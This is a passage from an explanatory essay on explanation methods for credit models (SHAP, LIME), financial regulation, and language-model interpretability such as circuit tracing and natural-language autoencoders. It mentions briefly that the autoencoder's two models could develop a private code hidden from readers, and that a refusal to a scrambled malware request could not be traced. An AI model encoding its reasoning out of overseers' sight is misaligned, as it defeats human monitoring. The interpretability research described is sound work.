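More than half of the firms used three or more methods. LIME was not among the two most popular, so the survey is much better evidence for the adoption of SHAP than of LIME. "Feature importance" here means a general ranking of a model's input variables, which could cover both average SHAP values and the less reliable counts of how often trees split on each variable.

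The survey also helps explain why SHAP was so popular. Gradient boosting, which builds ensembles of decision trees, accounted for 32% of all reported uses of AI, more than three times the share of the next most common type, and TreeSHAP runs fast on these models.

These figures cover insurers and investment firms as well as lenders, though, and retail banking accounted for just 11% of the reported uses. The most common use of AI was improving internal processes, followed by cybersecurity and fraud detection. A bank that used SHAP only to investigate fraud alerts would count as a SHAP user even if it used scorecards for all its lending decisions. The sample also included only 88 firms, so even if it were perfectly random, the margin of error around the 64% would be about 10 percentage points.

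The regulators published a fourth survey on 26 October 2026. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 105 completed the full questionnaire. The share using AI was 86%, compared with 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, although the regulators cautioned that changes in the survey's respondents and scope limit direct comparison.

The kind of AI seems to have changed more than the number of users. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include language models, made up 17% of reported uses in 2024, and generative AI made up 56% of reported systems in 2026. The categories and samples differ, so the two figures don't reliably measure growth. But a method that gives one number per input variable now poorly suits many of the systems that financial firms run.

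Firms do not yet seem to be letting these systems make credit decisions. Of the firms that completed the full 2026 survey, 80% had deployed AI agents (systems that can carry out multi-step tasks), but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% had or planned agents for sensitive activities such as initiating payments or approving customer outcomes.

### Whether anyone checked the explanations

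A firm can run SHAP on all its models without testing whether the results are right. The 2024 explainability figures count the firms that use each method, but don't show how many tested an explanation against the model, reran the method to see whether the answer changed, or rejected a model because of an explanation.

The use of several methods is similarly ambiguous, because the survey counts firms the same way regardless of how they use them. A firm with three methods might compare them and investigate when they disagree, or it might use one for notices, another for validation reports and a third because it came with the software.

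In the Bank of England survey, 88% of firms using AI said they monitored their models for accuracy and related measures, and 72% said they monitored robustness and stability. These measures test predictions, so an accurate, stable model can still come with a misleading explanation.

The survey's answers on understanding are another reason not to treat the use of a method as proof that it worked. Among firms that used AI or planned to, 46% said they only partially understood the AI they used, and 34% said they understood it completely. Firms attributed their partial understanding largely to models bought from third parties. The firms were assessing themselves, and one that trusted a faulty explanation might well have reported complete understanding. A witness for the regulators told a UK Parliament committee that some firms' models were "on the more complex end" and that management's understanding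 of them was imperfect.

Firms have since come to rely more on outside suppliers. DIGIT reports that third-party systems rose from 33% of the total in 2024 to 39% in 2026, and from 35% to 53% of the systems that firms rated highly material. About a third of respondents said that limited transparency constrained their use of external systems. In the full survey, 94% of firms had a firmwide AI policy or standard, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring of their systems, and a similar share reported periodic reviews.

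In the United States, much of the public evidence comes from people with a stake in the methods. For example, researchers at Wells Fargo worked out how to derive reason codes from Shapley values, which shows that a large bank took the approach seriously. Their paper does not establish how many of the bank's notices rely on it or how often the reasons are right.

### The US circular on complex algorithms

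For three years, US lenders had official guidance on using models they could not explain. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB stated that creditors must give specific reasons for a denial even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately, and that not understanding their own model is no defence.

In a footnote, the CFPB said that post hoc explanation methods approximate the model and that creditors must be able to validate the accuracy of the approximation. This may not be possible with less interpretable models, it added. On this view, a lender could not choose an opaque model, run SHAP and assume that it had met its duty.

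The circular did not prescribe a test, and the obvious ones are limited. Checking that SHAP values add up to the right total reveals little, because they do so by design, even with a poorly chosen baseline. A lender can measure how closely a LIME surrogate follows the model on altered copies of an applicant's data, but if those copies are unrealistic, a good fit is weak evidence about real applicants. A more useful test would be to change the variables named in the explanation and check whether the prediction changes more than when other variables change.

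The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025 along with 66 other documents, including a 2023 circular that warned lenders against relying on the regulation's sample list of reasons when none of them fitted. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the agency gave general grounds for withdrawing the whole batch: it wanted to issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden of compliance, it was cutting back its enforcement, and it did not think that anyone's reliance on the documents justified keeping them. The notice contains no finding that the advice on post hoc explanations was wrong.

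The agency called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" and said it would keep reviewing the documents but would not enforce or rely on them in the meantime.

The withdrawal did not remove the duty to give accurate reasons, which comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B. The circular explained the agency's reading of that law, and a notice based on a bad approximation can still breach the duty. Lawyers can also continue to use the withdrawn interpretations when they sue on behalf of consumers, according to NCLC (2025), a guide by the National Consumer Law Center. The withdrawal did remove an explicit warning to lenders that running an explanation method is not enough, and the prospect that the federal consumer regulator would act on that warning.

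### The 2026 guidance on model risk

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the SR 11-7 guidance with SR 26-2, which is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The new text keeps the main ideas of the old one, including that effective challenge requires expertise, independence and enough standing to bring about change. But the Federal Reserve and the other agencies now say that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on how the bank organises its risk management. A bank may therefore have more freedom in where it places its validators, provided they can still be objective.

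Explanation methods now have an official place in validation. On conceptual soundness, the agencies write that evaluating a model's theoretical construction may be important in some cases, while "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical in others. The latter suits a boosted ensemble, whose thousands of splits are not based on a theory of borrowers. Under this guidance, a SHAP report can be part of the evidence that a model is sound. The guidance calls for critical analysis of the evidence in general but sets no specific test for whether an interpretability measure is accurate.

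A bank could close that gap by validating the explanation method as a model in its own right. The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. KernelSHAP, which estimates attributions by regression, arguably fits that definition, though the agencies do not address the question. A bank that took this view would have to document the choice of baseline, test the method's limitations and monitor its results, just as it does for the loan model.

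SR 26-2 is also explicitly weaker guidance. It sets no enforceable standards, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for not following it. Supervisors can still act if poor model risk management leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. So a supervisor would not punish a bank under this guidance just for never checking its explanations, although the bank may be violating Regulation B if its notices are wrong.

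The guidance does not cover generative and agentic AI. The agencies call them "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave each bank to determine the right controls through its risk management. Suppose a bank uses a language model to extract applicants' income from their payslips, then passes the figure to a boosted ensemble that predicts default. The guidance covers the ensemble but not the language model. If the language model reads an applicant's income as too low, SHAP may correctly attribute the ensemble's rejection to low income, and the bank will give the applicant that reason even though they earn more.

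When the agencies released SR 26-2, they said they planned to request information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. British regulators have begun similar work with industry. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a June workshop on explainability in generative AI. Its leaders proposed a definition based on outcomes, focusing on understanding decisions and on whether systems behave as they should. This goal is broader than ranking input variables and closer to what a validator of a language model would need.

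### The European rules

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. An agency that only sells scores may therefore have to explain them too.

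In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, the Court set out what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough. She asked how the company had reached that result.

The Court held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be sufficient to tell her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. If the company believes the information contains trade secrets, it must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

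The suggestion about different data is close to a counterfactual explanation. SHAP values do not directly supply one, and a counterfactual may omit a reason that a US notice must contain, so a lender that operates in both places may need two methods for the same model. With either method, an explanation that sounds sensible but does not match the procedure "actually" used fails the Court's test.

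The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive adds a duty on lenders themselves when a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data. The consumer can demand human intervention, a clear explanation of the assessment and its logic, and a review of the decision. Member states had to apply these rules from 20 November 2026.

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates the systems more directly. It classes AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness or sets their credit scores as high-risk, except for systems that detect financial fraud. Providers must make high-risk systems transparent enough for lenders to interpret the output and use it properly, and must design them so that people can oversee them. The Act also gives people affected by certain decisions a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, unless other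 EU law already provides that right.

The Act's requirements for high-risk credit systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on a new date of 2 December 2027. The requirements are general, and the Act does not prescribe SHAP, LIME or any other method, or a way to measure whether an explanation is accurate.

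## How researchers explain the inside of a language model

A validator who can run SHAP on a loan model can run it on a language model with few changes. The prompt's tokens replace the input variables, and the probability of a particular next token replaces the predicted risk. The result shows which parts of the prompt affected the answer but not how the model produced it, so researchers have also developed methods that examine the model's internal activity.

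### Shapley values for tokens

The Mindful Modeler newsletter article *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* uses the example prompt "Is this the Krusty Krab?", which is eight tokens long. The model's most likely reply began with "No", which had a probability of about 36%. To explain that token, we switch off different combinations of the eight input tokens, record the log probability of "No" each time, and average each input token's contribution, just as we would average the contribution of each feature in a loan applicant's data.

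The user has to decide what "off" means for a token, which is the baseline problem again. Deleting a token can leave text that nobody would write, much as LIME can produce applicants who could not exist. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that unnatural text can change a model's response, for example by triggering a refusal. Replacing one place name with another keeps the sentence natural, but the attribution then measures the effect of naming one place rather than the other, not the effect of naming a place at all.

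Replies usually have more than one token. A six-token reply to an eight-token prompt has 48 attributions, one for each pair of prompt and reply tokens. Alternatively, the whole reply can be given a single score. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) runs the model on each shortened prompt and scores the resulting reply by its similarity to the original reply.

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, which creates a difficulty that loan models do not have. Suppose a prompt has two parts, A and B. The Shapley calculation uses the score for A alone twice, once to measure what A adds to an empty prompt and once to subtract from the full prompt's score to measure what B adds. If the model gives a different reply each time, the two scores do not cancel, and the attributions may not add up to the total. Naudot and colleagues make them add up by storing the first reply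 to each shortened prompt and reusing it, but a fresh set of replies could still produce different attributions.

The amount of computation is a bigger obstacle. Eight tokens have 256 subsets, which is manageable, but 100 tokens have about 10³⁰. TreeSHAP's shortcut doesn't work here because a language model has no branches to follow, so researchers have to run the model on a sample of the subsets and estimate the rest.

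### Sparse approximations

With so few subsets, it helps to know what kind of pattern to look for. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a film review containing the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Suppose a model gives these invented sentiment scores when we mask "never", "fails" or both. Positive numbers mean a favourable review.

| Words kept | Neither | "never" only | "fails" only | Both |
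|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment score | +2 | −2 | −2 | +3 |

Adding "never" first lowers the score by 4, and adding it after "fails" raises the score by 5, so its Shapley value is the average, +0.5. "Fails" also gets +0.5. The explanation therefore shows two mildly positive words, although either one alone makes the review negative.

SPEX gives coefficients to combinations of words as well as to single words. For a text with n words, the coefficient of a combination T is:

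F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) × Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| × f(S)

The sum runs over every set S of words we might keep, and f(S) is the model's score for that set. In the example, each word has a coefficient of −0.25, the pair has a coefficient of 2.25, and the constant is 0.25. The pair's coefficient alone predicts a score of +2.25 when we keep both words or neither and −2.25 when we keep just one, which is close to the scores in the table.

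Kang and colleagues rely on the observation that only a few combinations have large coefficients. They choose which words to mask with an error-correcting code, a technique engineers use to recover messages from noisy signals. Each important combination leaves a recognisable pattern in the model's outputs, so their software, SPEX, can identify it without testing every combination. SPEX works on inputs of about 1,000 words or sentences, while earlier methods for measuring interactions could handle only around 20.

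Even so, SPEX needs about 20,000 runs of the model for an input with 100 parts. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced this roughly tenfold by fitting a boosted tree ensemble to the language model's outputs on masked text, then calculating the coefficients from the trees. The surrogate is therefore the same type of model that lenders use SHAP to explain. Important combinations tend to build on smaller ones. In two tasks, when a combination was among the most important, on average more than 80% of the combinations formed by removing one part from it were too. Trees find such patterns easily because they split on one variable at a time.

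The coefficients still describe the trees, which may differ from the language model. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) correct for this difference. They calculate exact values for the trees, estimate separate values for the gap between the trees and the original model, and add the two. Their method had lower errors than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets. The correction reliably improved attributions to single inputs but could worsen estimates for larger combinations.

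These improvements make the estimate more accurate for a given way of removing words. But attribution to inputs doesn't show how a model represents those inputs or uses them across its layers, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field.

### Probes

Each layer of a language model has two main parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes each token's information separately. Both add their results to each token's list of numbers, which the next layer takes as input.

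The simplest way to interpret these numbers is with a probe, a small classifier that uses them to predict some property of the text. Suppose we want to know whether a model distinguishes dangerous chemistry questions from harmless ones. We collect examples of both, record the numbers at one layer, and fit a logistic regression, the kind of formula behind many traditional scorecards. If the probe classifies 90% of new questions correctly, the layer probably contains information about danger.

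But the model may not use the information a probe finds. A probe on loan files might predict each applicant's age even if the loan model ignored everything related to age. A flexible probe can also succeed by memorising. Researchers check for this by training a second probe on randomly assigned labels. If the second probe reaches 85% accuracy, the first probe's 90% is weak evidence about the model.

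A probe also requires someone to choose the property in advance, so a developer who never thought to look for a particular dangerous tendency would not build a probe for it.

### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers can search for the concepts a model represents without listing them in advance, but they cannot identify them just by examining the model's individual units, called neurons, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The leading explanation, called superposition, is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they spread each concept over many neurons.

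A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this mixing. It converts a token's list of numbers into a much longer list of learned features, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the original numbers from the few that remain. In the standard version, training minimises:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × Σ |zᵢ|

Here h is the original activity, ĥ is the rebuilt version, and zᵢ is the strength of learned feature i. The first term penalises inaccurate rebuilding, the second penalises the use of learned features, and λ sets the balance between them.

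Suppose the activity is two numbers, (3, 4), and the autoencoder has three learned features, with directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the activity exactly from 3 of A and 4 of B, or from 5 of C. Training favours C because its penalty is 5λ, compared with 7λ for A and B together.

The penalty also shrinks the strengths slightly. With λ at 0.1, the loss is lowest when C has a strength of 4.95 instead of 5, because the reduction in the penalty outweighs the added error. Some newer versions avoid this shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the strongest learned features, often between 32 and 150.

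At this point the learned features are unlabeled directions. To label a feature, researchers collect the passages of text in which it is most active and look for what the passages have in common. Often a language model does this work.

### Transcoders and circuits

A sparse autoencoder describes the activity at one place in the model. If one autoencoder finds a "Dallas" feature going into an MLP and another finds a "Texas" feature coming out, neither shows how the MLP computed "Texas" from "Dallas".

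Researchers train a transcoder on that step. It converts the MLP's input into a few active learned features and uses them to predict the MLP's output. The loss has the same form as before, except that the first term compares the prediction with the real output. A learned feature that responds to Dallas and adds information about Texas to the output therefore describes part of a computation.

Researchers call a set of connected steps a circuit. One way to find circuits is activation patching, in which they copy internal activity from one run of the model into another. Suppose they run a model on "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", then copy one component's activity from the Italian run into the French one. If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, that component carries information about the country. The second prompt serves as a baseline, and a different baseline could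 pick out different components. For instance, comparing Italy with France would not identify the components that detect a question about capitals, because they do the same thing in both runs.

Testing every connection this way is slow, so some methods estimate all the effects at once from the model's gradients, which measure how a small change in each connection would affect the output. The components in these circuits are usually whole MLPs or attention heads (the units that make up the attention part of a layer), and each has many functions, so a diagram may correctly identify the important components and still be hard to understand.

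### Circuit tracing: building a replacement model

In March 2025 researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, combined transcoders with circuits. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to a small 18-layer model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model released in October 2024.

They used cross-layer transcoders. A learned feature in an ordinary transcoder helps to predict the output of one MLP, while one in a cross-layer transcoder can contribute to the MLP in its own layer and every later one. The predicted output of the MLP at layer ℓ is:

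ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W(k→ℓ) × a(k)

The sum runs over every layer k up to and including ℓ. a(k) contains the strengths of the learned features at layer k, and W(k→ℓ) contains what each of those features writes to layer ℓ. Ameisen and colleagues trained all the layers together to minimise the total prediction error plus a sparsity penalty. The largest version had 10 million learned features for the 18-layer model, with an average of 88 active at each token, and 30 million for Haiku, with an average of 235 active.

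Cross-layer transcoders give shorter explanations than ordinary transcoders. Given the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a chain of seven steps, all Copenhagen features passing on the same information. Cross-layer transcoders reduced the chain to features in the first layer. The shorter explanation is easier to read, but if the original model repeats the information layer by layer, the explanation omits this.

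Replacing every MLP with the transcoder's predictions creates a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement built with the largest transcoder had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts where the original was right but gave its answer a probability below 80%. This excluded obvious continuations, which the replacement would probably have matched more often. Barez and colleagues caution that the test used short texts similar to the training data and a relatively small model.

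The replacement model does badly partly because its errors build up. A small mistake at layer 3 changes the input to layer 4, where the transcoder makes a further mistake on activity unlike any in its training data. The researchers therefore explain a particular answer by building a local replacement model for only the prompt that produced it.

They first run the original model and record its attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one. They then freeze these patterns and the factors the model uses to rescale its activity between layers. Finally, they add error terms to correct for what the transcoder missed. If part of an MLP's real output is 10 and the transcoder predicts 8, the error term is 2.

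With these corrections, the local replacement model exactly reproduces the original model's internal activity and output. It would do so even with a poor transcoder, because larger error terms would make up the difference. The exact match is therefore no more evidence of a good explanation than the fact that SHAP values add up to the right total.

### Circuit tracing: drawing the graph

Freezing the attention patterns and rescaling factors makes the connections between learned features linear. The effect of a source feature s on a target feature t is:

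A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here a(s) is the strength of the source and w(s→t) is the weight of the connection for this prompt. The contributions to a target add up to its total input, and the target becomes active if that total passes a threshold.

Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" has three inputs. A "Texas" feature contributes 3.6 (a strength of 4 times a weight of 0.9), a "capital" feature contributes 2.1, and an error term contributes −0.4, for a total of 5.3. We can read this sum like the points on a scorecard, although the weights may change with the next prompt. The thresholds still make the network as a whole nonlinear.

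The researchers draw these contributions as an attribution graph. Its nodes are the tokens, active learned features, error terms and possible outputs, and its edges are the linear effects. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the software keeps only the most influential nodes and edges. To measure influence, it takes the absolute value of each edge's weight and scales the weights of the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its scaled weights, and a node's influence is the total strength of its paths to the output.

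Ameisen and colleagues give figures for one prompt, in which the model completed an acronym. The pruning threshold is the share of the total influence to keep. The completeness score is the share of the input to the important nodes that the graph explains. It counts both error terms and pruned nodes as unexplained.

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
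| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

A graph with 27 nodes is easier to read than one with 236, but its explanation is much less complete. Lenders make a similar trade-off when they reduce hundreds of variables to four reasons.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used the method to study how Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, Dallas features activated Texas features, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". A weaker path ran directly from Dallas to Austin, so the model seemed to use a shortcut as well as the two-step route.

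The graph describes the local replacement model, so the researchers tested its predictions by intervening on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

### What the graphs leave out

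Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why it moved. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with the word "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally". The model picked out that word because "Aunt" came before it, but this step takes place in the attention pattern, so it is missing from the graph.

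They found the same gap with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, but did not show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year.

Error terms can also hide the important steps. When a user asked for malicious software in scrambled spelling, Haiku refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. The transcoder probably did poorly because the prompt was so unlike ordinary text. A developer investigating safety would especially want to understand prompts like this one.

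Lindsey and colleagues write that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are successes. The figure is a rough judgement by the method's developers of how often they understood something from a graph, whereas the 50% match rate measures how often next tokens matched for a smaller model.

### Explanations in words

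Circuit tracing leaves researchers with hundreds of labelled nodes to interpret. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces a method that produces ordinary sentences instead. Anthropic published the method in May 2026 and has used it in audits of its models.

A natural-language autoencoder consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives the internal activity at one token in one layer and writes a short description. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activity. If h is the original activity and z is the description, training minimises the average of:

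‖h − AR(z)‖²

AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. The reasoning is that if another model can rebuild the activity from a description, the description must contain a good deal of information about the activity.

The verbaliser produces nonsense at first because it has never received internal activity as input. The researchers therefore first train the verbaliser and the reconstructor on Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each token. The verbaliser learns to produce the summary from the activity, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. After this training, the reconstructions usually account for 30% to 40% of the variance in the activity.

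After that, the two models train together without any example descriptions. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions and gets a higher reward for those that lead to smaller reconstruction errors. Training them together raises the variance explained to between 60% and 80%.

The reconstruction loss does not require the descriptions to be readable or true, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. The researchers discourage this by penalising the verbaliser for drifting too far from its earlier way of writing, and the descriptions stay readable.

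But the verbaliser's descriptions can still contain false statements. Given a passage about a historical dynasty, the verbaliser might name a king the passage never mentions. This can happen because a description with the right dynasty and the wrong king may still lead to a fairly accurate reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims were more likely to be true if they appeared at several neighbouring tokens, so they look for recurring themes and give less weight to single details.

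Researchers can also use the descriptions to change what a model writes. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description at the end of that line suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description, changing the rabbit to a mouse and altering related words, and ran the reconstructor on both versions. They then added the difference between the two results to the model's activity. With a strong enough change, the model rhymed as intended about half the time, usually ending its line with "mouse" or "house".

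### How this compares with LIME

Circuit tracing is more like the methods used to explain credit scores than you would expect from its vocabulary. Like LIME, it involves building a simpler model of how the original model handles a single case, then studying the simpler model in place of the original.

| | LIME | Local replacement model |
|---|---|---|
| What it explains | One applicant's prediction | One next token after one prompt |
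| Data for fitting | Outputs for altered copies of the file | Activity at every layer on a large body of text |
| Match on the case itself | Approximate | Exact, because of the error terms |
| Units of the explanation | Named input variables | Learned features that someone has to label |
| Ways to test it | Change the applicant's file | Change the prompt or the internal activity |

Both models aim to match the original at one point, and both may diverge from it elsewhere. LIME may not match even there, as with the lines in the utilisation example that got the applicant's own risk wrong. Ameisen and colleagues compare their local model to a Taylor approximation, which replaces a complicated curve with a simpler one that agrees with it at a chosen point. Matching at one point is easy. The formulas 2x and x² both give 4 when x is 2, but when x is 3 they give 6 and 9, so a validator who checked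 only x = 2 could not tell them apart.

The replacement model has an advantage over LIME's surrogate because it has to match more than the final output. LIME would produce the same surrogate for any two loan models that gave the same outputs, however differently they worked inside. Ameisen and colleagues fit their transcoder to the output of every MLP, which rules out many wrong accounts of how the model reached its answer, but not all. They acknowledge that even a transcoder with no error on its training data might have learned a different computation from the model's, and that the difference would show up only on unfamiliar text.

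Interventions can narrow the possibilities further. A validator can test a LIME explanation by changing the applicant's utilisation, but LIME doesn't identify any intermediate steps to change. According to the graph for Dallas, the answer depended on an internal representation of Texas, a word that did not appear in the prompt. The researchers could test this by replacing that representation with one of California.

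But even full access to a model doesn't provide the named columns that a lender starts with. Learned features may not match the concepts that researchers want. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completed with the word "during" and looked for a learned feature that was active in all of them. They found none, because each feature covered only some of the contexts for the word. They therefore group related features by hand, much as lenders group delinquency variables into a single reason.

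Researchers can also mislabel a feature even when their measurements are correct. One learned feature that was active when Haiku added 36 and 59 responded to sums of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. From examples of ordinary text, the researchers had first thought it represented any total ending in 5. They found the mistake by testing all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99, but they could not list every possible input for a concept like danger or refusal.

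## Mathematical proofs: what an explanation can and cannot determine

A proof applies to every model that meets its conditions, whether the model scores loans or writes text. Proofs should therefore be the easiest evidence to carry over from credit scoring to language models, provided the conditions still hold.

### One loan model, two correct answers

Shapley values are unique only for a fixed game. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) proves uniqueness for a given model, applicant and rule for filling in "absent" variables. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) lists many ways to set up the game and argues that their results differ so much that the uniqueness theorem becomes meaningless.

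Suppose a lender buys data from two credit bureaus, A and B, and each supplies a flag that is 1 if the applicant recently paid late and 0 otherwise. The flags always agree, and half of all applicants have a 1. The model reads only flag A. It predicts a 20% risk of default if flag A is 1 and 0% if it is 0, so the average prediction is 10%. For an applicant with a 1 on both flags, we have to explain why the prediction is 10 percentage points above average.

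To calculate Shapley values, we need a prediction for the case where we know flag B but not flag A. We could draw flag A from all applicants, which breaks the correlation between the flags. Half the draws are 1, so the average risk is 10%. Or we could preserve the correlation by drawing flag A only from applicants whose flag B is 1. Every draw is then 1, so the risk is 20%.

| Flags we know | Neither | A only | B only | Both |
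|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk with the correlation broken (%) | 10 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Risk with the correlation respected (%) | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

If we break the correlation between the flags, flag A adds 10 points in either order and flag B adds nothing, so the attributions are 10 and 0. If we keep the correlation, whichever flag we learn first adds all 10 points, so averaging over the two orders gives each flag 5. Researchers call these the interventional and observational versions, and both satisfy all of Shapley's conditions.

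The answer of 10 and 0 describes what happens if someone changes one entry in the file. Correcting flag B would not help the applicant, so a notice that named it would send them to the wrong bureau. The answer of 5 and 5 describes how well each flag predicts the model's output, and someone who saw only flag B could predict every decision. This would matter to an auditor if B recorded membership of a protected group and the lender had deliberately left it out of the model, because an attribution of 0 would not reveal that the decisions followed group membership exactly.

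### The argument over correlated variables

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) use a similar pair of identical variables to argue for breaking the correlation. They reason that a model's inputs cause its output, regardless of what causes what in the real world, so we should measure an input's effect by setting its value without changing the other inputs. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP in a way that preserves the correlation, and broke it only to simplify the calculation. Janzing and colleagues think the simplified calculation should have been the definition.

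Sundararajan and Najmi object that respecting the correlation between variables can give credit to variables the model doesn't use. They trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients. It used only three of the ten variables, but the other seven also received nonzero attributions. They also found that if nobody else in the data shares any of a person's exact values, as can happen with precise data, every variable gets an equal share of the credit, because any one value is enough to identify the person. Treating similar values as equal avoids this, but someone has to decide how close the values must be.

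One proposal is to fill in absent variables from a single reference input, a method that has its own uniqueness proof. The Wells Fargo procedure for reason codes does much the same with its reference applicant. Using a single reference removes the argument about correlation between variables, but the user still has to choose the reference.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) call the choice a catch-22 in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. Breaking the correlation means running the model on applicants unlike any in the data, such as one with a 1 on flag A and a 0 on flag B. A second model that uses only flag B would make the same prediction as the first for every applicant in the data, but its attributions would be 0 for flag A and 10 for flag B. The explanation therefore depends on how the models treat files the lender has never seen.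 That may be useful here, because an error at one bureau would produce such a file. It is much less useful when the altered file is impossible, for example when one variable is the product of two others.

Respecting the correlation has a different problem, which is that the answer depends on which variables we list. If the lender adds a matching flag from a third bureau, each flag's share falls from 5 points to 3.3, even if the model ignores the new flag. Kumar and colleagues warn that two fairness audits of the same model could produce different figures for this reason.

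*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee, 2020), a reply from SHAP's creators, argues that whether to break or keep the correlations between variables depends on the purpose of the explanation. The paper tested both approaches on a logistic regression trained on loans from the lending site LendingClub. Each applicant's variables were ranked by Shapley value, and up to ten were set to their averages, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk fell much faster with the rankings that broke the correlations. This was almost bound to happen, because in a logistic regression those Shapley values equal the change in log odds from setting each variable to its average, which is what the test measured.

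In their other test, respecting the correlation worked better because the aim was to learn about biology rather than the model. They took gene readings from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The model they trained tended to use only one gene from a correlated group, so spreading the credit across the group recovered more of the 40.

The philosophical paper *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) criticises the preference for explanations that are "true to the model" because that preference separates the model from the population it affects. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the preference as a source of controversy.

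For a US adverse action notice, the case for breaking the correlation is stronger, because Regulation B requires reasons that the lender actually considered or scored, and the model in the example does not use flag B. Common software also gives flag B no credit, since KernelSHAP breaks the correlation and TreeSHAP cannot credit a variable that none of the trees use. A fairness audit would need a different calculation, and a simple check of how closely the predictions follow group membership may be enough.

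### Why an attribution may not predict the effect of a change

Even with one variable and an agreed baseline, an applicant may not be able to work out what to do from an attribution. Suppose the baseline consists of two reference applicants, one with 20% utilisation and one with 90%. Two models give these predictions at different levels of utilisation, and both are linear between those levels.

| Utilisation | 20% | 60% | 65% | 70% | 90% |
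|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk in model 1 (%) | 5 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 19 |
| Risk in model 2 (%) | 13 | 17 | 16 | 15 | 11 |

Both models predict an average risk of 12% for the two reference applicants and a risk of 15% for an applicant at 70% utilisation, so utilisation gets an attribution of +3 points in both. But reducing utilisation to 65% lowers the predicted risk in model 1 and raises it in model 2. Someone who sees only the attribution can't tell which model the lender is using.

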